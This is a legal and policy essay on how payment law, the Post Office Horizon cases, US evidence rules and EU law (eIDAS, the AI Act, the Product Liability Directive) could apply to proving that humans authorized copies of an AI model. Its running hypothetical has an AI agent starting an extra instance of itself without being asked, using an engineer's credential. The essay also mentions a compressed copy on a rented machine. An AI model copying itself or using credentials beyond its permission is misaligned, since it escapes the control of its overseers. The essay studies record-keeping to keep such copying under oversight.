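Patco was a construction company in Maine that used online banking mainly to pay its staff, always on Fridays and from its own offices. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals totaling $588,851.26 from its account. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left a loss of $345,444.43.

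The thieves had supplied Patco's password and the right answers to its security questions, so the login records looked valid. But the bank's software also gave every payment a risk score out of 1,000. The first fraudulent payment, of $56,594, scored 790, while Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank was reviewing the scores, and the bank didn't warn Patco.

In *Patco Construction Company v. People's United Bank* (2012), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank had set its system to ask security questions for every payment over $1, which gave any malicious program on Patco's computers more chances to record the answers. The bank then ignored warnings from its own software. The court overturned a ruling for the bank and sent the case back, leaving open whether Patco had neglected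 duties of its own. The bank later settled by repaying the loss with interest.

On March 17, 2010, a thief stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property sales, and sent it to an account in Cyprus. An employee had fallen for a phishing email, and malicious software let the thief log in with the employee's password while imitating the employee's computer.

Choice's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", in which one employee enters a payment and a second, with a separate login, approves it. Choice declined in writing. Some months before the theft, Choice asked whether the bank could block transfers abroad. The bank said it could not and suggested dual control again, but Choice declined again.

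The Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Choice had refused dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each payment. It argued that the procedure didn't suit an office where often only one of the two employees was in, but the court answered that the second could approve a payment later. Since dual control was reasonable for Choice, the loss fell on Choice. The court also rejected the argument that a bank must have someone check whether each payment looks suspicious. That seems to conflict with *Patco*, but there the bank's software had already flagged the payments as suspicious.

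A bank that follows a reasonable security procedure can still be liable if it fails the good-faith test. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* (2011), a federal trial judge in Michigan found the bank's procedure reasonable but ruled that the bank had not proved good faith. It had accepted more than 90 fraudulent orders in a few hours on the account of a customer that rarely sent wires, and the customer lost about $560,000. Under a similar test, a launch service that let one credential start hundreds of instances in a morning would have trouble defending itself, even if every request had passed its checks.

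In a newer case, *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the victim's own staff sent the money. Studco, a maker of building products, received forged emails that seemed to come from a steel supplier and gave new bank details. It paid more than $550,000 into the scammers' account at the credit union, in payments that named the supplier as the recipient. The Fourth Circuit held that the credit union was not liable unless it actually knew that the name and account number didn't match. The credit union's software had produced alerts, but nobody read them. Unread warnings counted against the bank in *Patco* because the test there was reasonableness, but Studco's claim fell under a different section of Article 4A, which requires actual knowledge.

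Studco's position resembles that of the Bybit signers, who approved a transaction after an altered page misled them. American law treats such a payment as authorized. The new European text does too, but it makes banks refund consumers, though not companies, if the fraudster posed as their bank. A rule on AI copies would need to specify separately how to treat an approver who signed for 2,000 instances while the screen showed 200.

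### An instance started with a valid credential

In the case of the 203 instances, an AI agent started one of the extra instances without being asked, using an engineer's valid credential that it had for other work. Suppose that an outside cloud firm runs the launch service. The developer is then in the position of the bank's customer, and a launch request is like a payment order. The service checked the credential as the two companies had agreed and started the instance.

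Under a rule modeled on the new European text, the cloud firm would have to prove that the developer consented. Its log would record a valid credential, but that would not necessarily be enough. The firm could argue that the engineer consented to whatever the agent did with the credential by giving it to the agent. It could also argue that an agent the developer set up is not a "third party", since the drafters plainly had human thieves in mind. But the firm would still bear the burden of proof, and without evidence that someone had wanted this launch, the instance would count as unapproved.

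Under a rule modeled on Article 4A, the launch would count as the developer's order, provided that checking a credential was a reasonable procedure and the cloud firm acted in good faith. The exception in section 4A-203 wouldn't protect the developer, because the agent ran on the developer's own systems and got the credential there.

Small differences in the facts would change the American answer more often than the European one. The table assumes that the developer has not waived the European rule.

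| Change to the facts | European model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unapproved, unless the cloud firm has further evidence | Counts as the developer's order |
| The service had a written instruction to stop at 200 and ignored it | Unapproved | Doesn't count |
| Software flagged the launch as abnormal and nobody looked | Unapproved | Probably doesn't count, as in *Patco* |
| The developer had refused two-person approval and accepted the risk in writing | Unapproved, though the developer might bear the cost if the refusal was grossly negligent | Counts, as in *Choice Escrow* |
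| The engineer had told the agent to start the instance | Approved, if the cloud firm can prove it | Counts |

The second row determines whether Ruth Haddad's limit of 200 has legal effect. Under the American rule, the limit would have no effect if it appeared only on a form in the developer's files. If the developer had sent it to the cloud firm in writing, the firm could not rely on the credential for the 201st launch.

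The American rule determines who bears the loss from a disputed payment, and it treats an order as the customer's even if no person gave it. Using it to decide whether a human had authorized an AI copy would defeat the purpose of requiring human authorization, because an agent with a valid credential could supply the approval. A regulator could still use the rule to assign responsibility. The developer would be responsible for the copy as if it had launched it itself, and would separately have to prove, under a burden like the European one, that a person had approved it.

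### When nobody disputes the record

Payment law relies on customers to complain. Patco contacted its bank within about a week of the first theft because its money was missing. The deadlines for complaining are based on the assumption that customers read their statements. Customers have up to 18 months from the payment under the new European text, and American businesses generally have one year.

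An AI copy may have no such customer. A developer that runs its own launch service is both the bank and the customer. It wants an inspector to believe its approval records, and so may the approver, who could lose a job over an unapproved launch. Suppose an instance starts without permission on October 9, and on October 12 Haddad uses her own key to sign an approval dated October 8. The signature is genuine, and if the inspector asked for her account of events, as the new European text requires banks to do, she would confirm the approval. The security procedures in *Patco* and *Choice Escrow* would not help either, because they were meant to keep out impostors, and Haddad is the legitimate holder of the key.

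The burden of proof is still worth adopting, because then the inspector doesn't have to prove that an approval never existed. But the supporting evidence would have to come from a party with nothing to gain from the record, such as an outside service that timestamped the approval before the launch.

The analogy holds better when the dispute is between the developer and the approver. If an instance caused serious harm, the developer might produce a receipt with Haddad's signature, and she might reply that someone else had used her key. Personal penalties like those in the planned Human Control Over AI Act would give her a strong reason to say so. The developer would hold the logs, as a bank does, and she would have little evidence beyond her memory and perhaps her phone. The European rules would suit this dispute well, since they put the burden of proof on whoever keeps the records and don't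 require the other side to produce evidence it couldn't reasonably have.

The dispute over the compressed copy on the rented machine also has two sides with opposed interests. The rental firm wants its fee and has records showing that someone rented the machine in the developer's name. The developer wants to show that it did not rent the machine. Each side will probably look for weaknesses in the other's evidence, and an inspector could use what both find. A court might well hold the developer to the rental contract under a rule like Article 4A, but that ruling would not establish whether anyone at the developer had approved the copy.

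A regulator could also prompt complaints that would not otherwise arise. It could collect the approval records regularly and send each approver a private statement of the approvals in their name, much as a bank sends a list of payments. Haddad could then bypass her employer and report any approval she didn't recognize. The statements would expose a stolen key or an approval that the developer had signed on her behalf, but not an approval that she and the developer had agreed to backdate.

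## Computer records in court: the Post Office Horizon cases

European payment law makes the bank prove that a payment was genuine, partly because the bank holds the records. Criminal courts in the United Kingdom gave far less protection to the people who ran Post Office branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offenses such as theft, fraud and false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system.

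Self-employed sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied and operated, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted £5,000 less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money. It also investigated suspected thefts itself and was the prosecutor in about 700 of the cases, so it controlled much of the evidence even though it was the supposed victim.

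### The presumption that the computer worked

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Judges then applied an older common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

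A defendant therefore had to point to signs of a fault before prosecutors had to prove that the computer was reliable. Sub-postmasters could see only their own screens and printouts, while Fujitsu held the list of known errors, the support engineers' notes and the detailed record of what each branch had entered.

The Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, in southern England, over a shortfall of about £75,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon and asked for records that might reveal a fault. A jury convicted her of theft in October 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Around the time of the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a fault called the Receipts and Payments Mismatch, which had affected about 60 branches. They noted its possible effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but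 the jury never heard about the fault.

Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but that is weak evidence that it was right about the few that ended up in court. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account out of every 10,000, or about 14 a year. If thefts cause another 20 shortfalls, then 14 of the 34 suspected branches, or 41%, have lost nothing. A launch log with a very low error rate could mislead an inspector in the same way, because the inspector will look hardest at the few launches that seem irregular.

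### What the High Court found in 2019

A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, sued the Post Office. One of the two main trials dealt with Horizon itself, and Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment in it on December 16, 2019. The High Court (2019) found that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust and that its successor's reliability was questionable. He judged the version introduced in 2017 to be better.

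The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists Horizon's faults and the years in which they affected branches. In the Dalmellington bug, the screen appeared to freeze while a user was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash to a small branch. The user pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. AI agents that repeat a launch request because they received no confirmation could similarly make a count of instances too high.

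Fraser compared the Post Office's defense of Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office's expert had calculated that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, but Fraser held that the calculation rested on unsupportable assumptions and had no value as evidence.

The finding on remote access matters most for approval records. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone outside a branch could change the branch's accounts. Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. In the first version of Horizon, an entry inserted through a branch's computer could carry the user ID of whoever was logged in there, so it looked as if that person had made it.

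The logs of Fujitsu's most powerful accounts couldn't establish who had done what, because Fujitsu had kept them only since 2009 and until 2015 they recorded when someone logged on and off but not what that person did in between. Fujitsu's witnesses corrected parts of their written evidence on remote access after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described the practice. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence from factual and expert witnesses. Patrick Green had led the claimants' legal team.

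### The appeals, the 2024 Act and the review

On April 23, 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. The court said the Post Office had treated shortfalls reported by an unreliable system as certain losses and left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

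By early 2024, the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Many people had not appealed, and in old cases much of the evidence had disappeared. Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which took effect on May 24, 2024. It quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without a review of each case. Scotland passed a similar law. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people, because nobody could reliably separate them from the innocent.

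The presumption itself remained in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it from January 21 to April 15, 2025. The respondents included Stephen Mason, a specialist in electronic evidence (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*), and academics who study AI in criminal justice (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025, *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*). The government that opened the review left office in 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have published a response.

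Restoring the old rule, which required prosecutors to show that a computer had worked properly, might not be enough. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group saw a "clear case" that convictions linked to Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, were unsafe. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when the rule was still in force, so if the group is right, the rule did not protect those defendants.

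### An approval under someone else's name

In the case of the 203 instances, an AI agent started the extra instance with an engineer's credential, and the log records the launch under the engineer's name. Suppose that instance causes serious harm in England, and prosecutors charge the engineer with launching it without permission. Prosecutors could rely on the presumption, while the engineer would need the agent's transcripts and the records of who had used the credential, all of which the employer holds.

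Even if a judge presumes that the launch service was operating correctly, its records show only which account launched the instance. The prosecution would still have to prove that the engineer, and not the agent, made the request. Horizon's users faced problems of both reliability and attribution, because a false entry could come from a bug or from a Fujitsu employee using a function that worked as intended.

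If prosecutors charged the developer instead, the presumption could work in the developer's favor. The developer would produce a log showing an approval for every launch, and the regulator would have to find evidence of a fault in a system it had never operated. Putting the burden of proof on whoever keeps the records, as European payment law does, would avoid this.

### How a record gets into an American court

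Admitting a record only allows a judge or jury to consider it. They still decide how much weight to give it, meaning how far they believe it. Before admitting a record, American federal courts require authentication, which means the party offering it must present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is.

Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a party to authenticate a record by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it gives accurate results. For a launch log, an engineer might explain that the launch service writes an entry before it starts each instance, and that tests have compared the entries with the instances actually running.

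Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace that witness. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the rule combines the test in Rule 901(b)(9) with the certificate procedure for business records. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives examples such as the contents of a website, app data and a security system's records of people entering a building. The certificate must contain the facts that a witness would have supplied, and the other side must get notice and a fair chance to examine the record and the certificate.

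Rule 902(14) covers copies of data. An examiner who collects the launch log can hash the original and the copy, then certify that the hashes match. If an AI agent had changed the log before the examiner copied it, the copy would include the change.

The next obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside the courtroom when a party offers them to prove what they assert. Under the rules as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, only a person can make such a statement, so an entry that software creates automatically is not hearsay. An explanation that an engineer types into the log usually is hearsay. Ruth Haddad's signed approval is not hearsay if the company offers it to show that she gave permission, because she gave permission by signing it.

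Rule 803(6), the business records exception, can let in the engineer's explanation. The treatise section *§ 33.10 Business Records* lists the requirements. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The organization must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must confirm this, unless the party offering the record supplies a certificate. The judge then admits the record unless the opponent shows that its source or the way it was made suggests that it is untrustworthy.

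An engineer's note written on October 12 to explain an unapproved launch on October 9 would be open to challenge. It was written late, and the company may have asked for it only because an inspector was coming. A regulator could still use the note against the company, because under the rules a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them.

Rule 803(7) is especially useful for proving that no approval existed. The rule, reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that an event didn't happen, provided that the organization regularly recorded such events and the opponent doesn't show that the records are untrustworthy. An inspector could use it if the company logged every approval and nobody could find one for the 201st launch. In a criminal trial, though, a certificate reporting that a search found nothing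 would not usually be enough. The Supreme Court treated such certificates as testimony in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), so the defendant can insist on questioning the person who searched.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 901(b)(9) mixes two questions, whether a record is genuine and whether the system that produced it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that an official memo of October 2025 criticized the rule for this but warned that abolishing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. Furman (2026) separates the two questions in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, stating that certification under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability.

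The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, proposed Rule 707 to close part of this gap. American courts already test the reliability of an expert witness's methods, but the test doesn't clearly apply if a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives an early version that would have applied the same test to "machine-generated evidence" and exempted basic scientific instruments.

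In public comments on the proposal, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, while others thought a rule was premature. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and requires notice to the other side.

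Rule 707 is not in force. On May 7, 2026, the advisory committee decided not to put the redraft out for another round of comments, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That fall, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving toward shelving their AI rules project.

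The redraft would probably not cover an ordinary launch log, because recording a launch is neither a prediction nor a decision. It would probably cover an AI system's conclusion that the compressed copy on the rented machine descends from the company's model, or an AI-written summary of thousands of transcripts. Without the rule, a party might try to present either of these through an employee who merely ran the program.

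A related gap is that no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness from repeating an AI's statement in court, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out in a forthcoming article presented in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). For example, an engineer might testify that an agent said Haddad had approved a launch. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would make the engineer's account inadmissible unless an exception applied.

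The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under this rule, an approver who claimed that someone had used AI to fabricate an approval message would first have to present evidence of it. The company would then have to prove that the message was more likely than not authentic. In a survey by the federal courts' research center, only fifteen judges reported having dealt with deepfake issues, and the committee saw no need to act yet.

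### European presumptions for signatures, seals, timestamps and ledgers

The European Union attaches presumptions to particular services, not to computers in general. Under eIDAS, the regulation behind Mandato's qualified signatures, a court can't reject an electronic record as evidence solely because it is electronic or because no qualified provider was involved. A company could therefore offer an ordinary launch log, and the court would decide how much to believe it. Records that use services from qualified providers get stronger treatment. Amendments adopted in 2024 added the category for ledgers.

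| Qualified service | Legal effect under eIDAS | What a court would still have to decide about an AI copy |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Equivalent to a handwritten signature | Whether the signer had the power to approve it, and what the terms covered |
| Electronic seal | The sealed data are presumed intact and their stated origin correct | Which person in the sealing organization made the decision |
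| Timestamp | The date and time are presumed accurate and the data intact | Whether a person approved the copy, and when it started |
| Electronic ledger | The entries are presumed intact and in the right chronological order | Whether the entries are true, and whether any launch is missing |

The timestamp would help most against backdating. A qualified timestamp from October 12 on Haddad's backdated approval would prove only that the approval existed by that day, three days after the launch.

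The ledger presumption would not have protected the sub-postmasters. If Horizon had written its transactions to a qualified ledger, the £8,000 delivery would still have appeared four times, and an entry that a Fujitsu employee made under a sub-postmaster's ID would still have looked genuine. The sub-postmaster would also have faced a presumption that nobody had altered the entries after they were recorded.

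Evidence can rebut each presumption, and national law largely determines what happens when someone disputes a signature. Under Germany's code of civil procedure, for example, a valid qualified signature is strong initial evidence that the key's owner made the statement. To overcome that evidence, the other side must prove facts that raise serious doubts. If Haddad said that an AI agent had used her signing device, a German court would expect evidence, such as a record of the agent's access to her computer.

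### What a court needs alongside a launch log

A court that receives the log for the 200 approved instances can judge its weight only with evidence from outside the log:

- **Who could write to it.** The company should list every person, program and supplier that could add, change or delete entries, with a record of what each did. The list must include AI agents with access to an employee's account. The Horizon judgment turned partly on access that the Post Office had denied.
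- **Known faults.** The company should produce its error reports for the period, including unresolved ones, and its counts of lost and duplicate entries. For the accidental replacement, the court would want reports of similar errors by the orchestration software.
- **How the company preserved it.** The court needs to know who copied the log and when, what hash the copy had, and what the company had already deleted. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office recorded that someone had given an instruction to destroy minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.
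- **A witness or certificate.** Someone who understands the system must explain how it creates entries and where it fails. The same barrister concluded that a Fujitsu expert witness had not told the courts about faults he knew of. A certificate saves time when nobody disputes the record, but a contested log needs a witness whom the other side can question, preferably one who doesn't work for the company.

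The party challenging a computer record needs this material early enough to use it. In 2020 the Ministry of Justice asked Mason and eight other lawyers and computer scientists for advice, and they proposed a two-stage procedure. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, its security and audit reports, and evidence that the organization managed errors properly. If those documents raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record. For a launch log, the first stage would mostly require documents that a well-run company already keeps.

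## Logging duties in the EU AI Act and the cost of missing records

A launch log can help a court only if the company made and kept one. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require automatic logs for some AI systems. Under a new EU directive on defective products, a company can lose a lawsuit for withholding its records. But neither law requires a record for each copy of a model. The American laws and voluntary commitments don't either, and the published outlines of this year's bills contain no such duty.

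### What companies must record and keep

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, lending and policing, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act calls a company that supplies a system under its own name a provider, and an organization that uses one in its work a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text as the EU revised it in July 2026:

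- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system has become risky or when someone has substantially modified it, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works.
- Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless another law, especially on data protection, sets a different period.
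- Articles 11 and 18 require the provider to write technical documentation before the system reaches the market, keep it up to date and hold it for 10 years after the system's release.
- Article 21 lets authorities obtain the documentation and logs on a reasoned request. Article 74 adds access to training data, and to source code if documents and tests have not settled the matter.

Article 12 doesn't specify whether to log a launch. According to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so companies have to decide based on the system's purpose and their own risk assessment. A provider could reasonably leave out one more identical instance, because it changes nothing about the system. It would have more reason to log an instance that an AI agent started by itself, which could be a sign of risk. A compressed copy might count as a substantial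 modification if the provider didn't plan for compression in its original assessment and the copy no longer met the Act's accuracy requirements.

Article 17 requires providers to write down the responsibilities of managers and staff. If that document covered launches, an inspector could use it to check whether Ruth Haddad had the power to approve them, but not whether she had approved any.

The company in the case of the 203 instances might not have to keep any of these records, because a model that answers customers' questions is probably not high-risk. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. This exclusion covers many of the copies inside an AI developer's own laboratory, where the July 2026 incident at OpenAI began.

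The July changes strengthened enforcement against large developers. Where one company builds both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it, the European Commission's AI Office now supervises the system, with some exceptions. Under the Council of the European Union's published text, the Office can order the company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act. This would be useful soon after an incident, when the company might otherwise delete its logs on schedule. Officials can also enter business premises, copy records and seal them. A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

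### Two people must check a match

The third paragraph of Article 12 contains the article's only requirement to record people's identities. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. European Commission's *Article 12* lists what the log must contain at a minimum, and each item has a counterpart for AI copies:

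| Log of a face-recognition system | Possible log of AI copies |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Start and stop of each instance |
| Database that the system searched | List of approved weight files |
| Input that led to a match | Request that led to a launch |
| People who verified the match | People who approved the launch |

Suppose a stadium's system matches a visitor's face with a photo of a banned fan. Two guards must check the images before anyone turns the visitor away, and the log has to identify both of them. A rule on AI copies could likewise require two people to approve each copy before it is made, and require the log to identify both.

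Records that meet these requirements can still be weak evidence of human authorization. Article 12 doesn't require a signature or any protection against later edits, so a typed name would seem to satisfy it. Article 14(5) doesn't require the two people to use different screens, so one altered display could mislead both, as happened to the signers at Bybit.

The two-person check also has an exception that could be large. The check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and authorities in these areas are some of the most likely users of such systems. If a rule on copies had a similar exception, companies would probably argue that approving each automatic replacement was disproportionate, and most launches might then be exempt.

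Article 26(10) is in some ways a better model. It covers police who search recorded footage for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. They must request authorization, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts is exempt. If authorization is refused, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must document every use in the police file, which regulators can ask to see, and send regulators annual reports, which may combine several deployments.

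Under such a rule, a developer couldn't vouch for its own approvals. If approval were refused, the developer would have to stop the AI copy and delete any weights stored for it. The 48-hour window would have to be removed, because the Beijing red line requires approval before the copying. An outside authority couldn't review 260 starts a month from every company, so it would have to approve deployment orders instead.

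### When the AI Act's duties start

The logging, documentation and two-person duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties start |
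|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, policing and biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before these dates | August 2, 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

Other systems already on the market come under the duties only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Starting more copies doesn't change a system's design, so a company could probably run more copies of an old system without having to log anything.

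The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and lawmakers thought this would raise companies' costs too much. A duty to record every copy would face the same objection, and nobody has written a standard for it.

### How a missing record can count against a company

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation when a defective product, including software, injures them or damages their property or personal data. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 shift some of that burden when the company holds the evidence.

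Suppose the company in the case of the 203 instances sells a health assistant that runs on its model. A user follows the assistant's advice about insulin and ends up in the hospital. She suspects that a badly compressed copy gave the advice, but only the company knows which copies were running.

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her medical records.
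2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. This could include the launch log and Haddad's approvals. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
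4. The company can try to rebut both presumptions.

If the log no longer exists, the company could argue that it has withheld nothing, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The user could still argue that a system without a legally required log breaks a mandatory safety requirement, which also leads to a presumption of defect. This argument would work only after the AI Act's logging duty starts to apply, and only if the court agreed that the duty was meant to prevent this kind of harm. She could also argue that the missing log makes her case excessively difficult to prove. If the court agreed, it would have to presume the defect once she showed that one was likely.

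A company that keeps logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could lack the evidence it needs for most of the time in which someone could sue. People have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation usually ends 10 years after the product reached the market.

Approval records also help determine who is responsible for an altered copy. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it or authorizes someone else to make it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's liability. If the harmful answer came from the compressed copy on the rented machine, the user's claim could depend on whether anyone at the company had authorized the compression. The company could also defend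 itself by proving it had never put that copy into service. A log with no entry for the copy would be good evidence of this if the log were complete, but much weaker evidence if it had gaps.

The presumption concerns defects, so it can't establish that a copy lacked approval. It also doesn't help an inspector who finds 203 instances but no injured person.

The directive covers only products that a company first supplied or used in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original text put the date one day later, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). AI developers update their models often, so many existing AI products could soon come under the directive.

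People generally can't enforce a directive against a company until their country has put it into national law, which the 27 member states must do by December 9, 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Finland and Sweden were planning a lower threshold for the presumption that helps people who have difficulty proving their claims, which may conflict with the directive's ban on national variations.

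### American laws and commitments

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer and how they manage risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If they remove sensitive passages from a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a record of who approved a copy.

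Under SB 53, California can still fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its own published framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, includes multi-party approval and detailed logging for access to unreleased weights. A developer that promised in its framework to record every launch could be fined for failing to do so, but it could also leave that promise out.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety measures, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Like SB 53, it doesn't require a record for each copy.

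The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include launch records, but none of the announced steps mentions such records.

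### Bills before Congress

None of the following proposals is law:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit the rate at which a model is used, as well as to shut it down, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A company would need a reliable count of its running instances to show that it had obeyed either kind of order, but the bill's duty to preserve weights and telemetry begins only after a shutdown order.
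- The planned Human Control Over AI Act would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to a new federal agency, according to Stan. Its penalties for employees who disable logging assume that logs exist, but the published summary doesn't specify what they should contain.
- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would have licensed outside organizations audit developers' safety frameworks and governance. It counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. But its definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to a third party, so a developer that started 2,000 instances for its own use would not have deployed anything. A section on "federalization" of state laws could also displace rules like California's.
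- *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, would create an agency to monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. The agency could confirm the destruction only if it knew where every copy was, but the summary contains no duty to keep such a list.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy dangerous systems. A test of a model covers all its identical copies, so it would not indicate how many copies the company may run.

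### Should the law require a record for each copy?

The best argument for a per-copy duty is that a missing record would itself be a breach. An inspector who found an unrecorded instance could then act without having to prove who started it or why. Without the duty, the inspector has to prove that nobody approved the instance, and the company can reply that it doesn't log every launch. A complete list would also help a company that has to stop every instance of a model quickly.

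Storage is a weak objection to keeping these records. A large developer that ran 50,000 instances and replaced each one once a day would create 18.25 million records a year. At two kilobytes each, they would take up 36.5 gigabytes, less than one compressed copy of the 100-billion-weight model. Software can easily write and search that many records.

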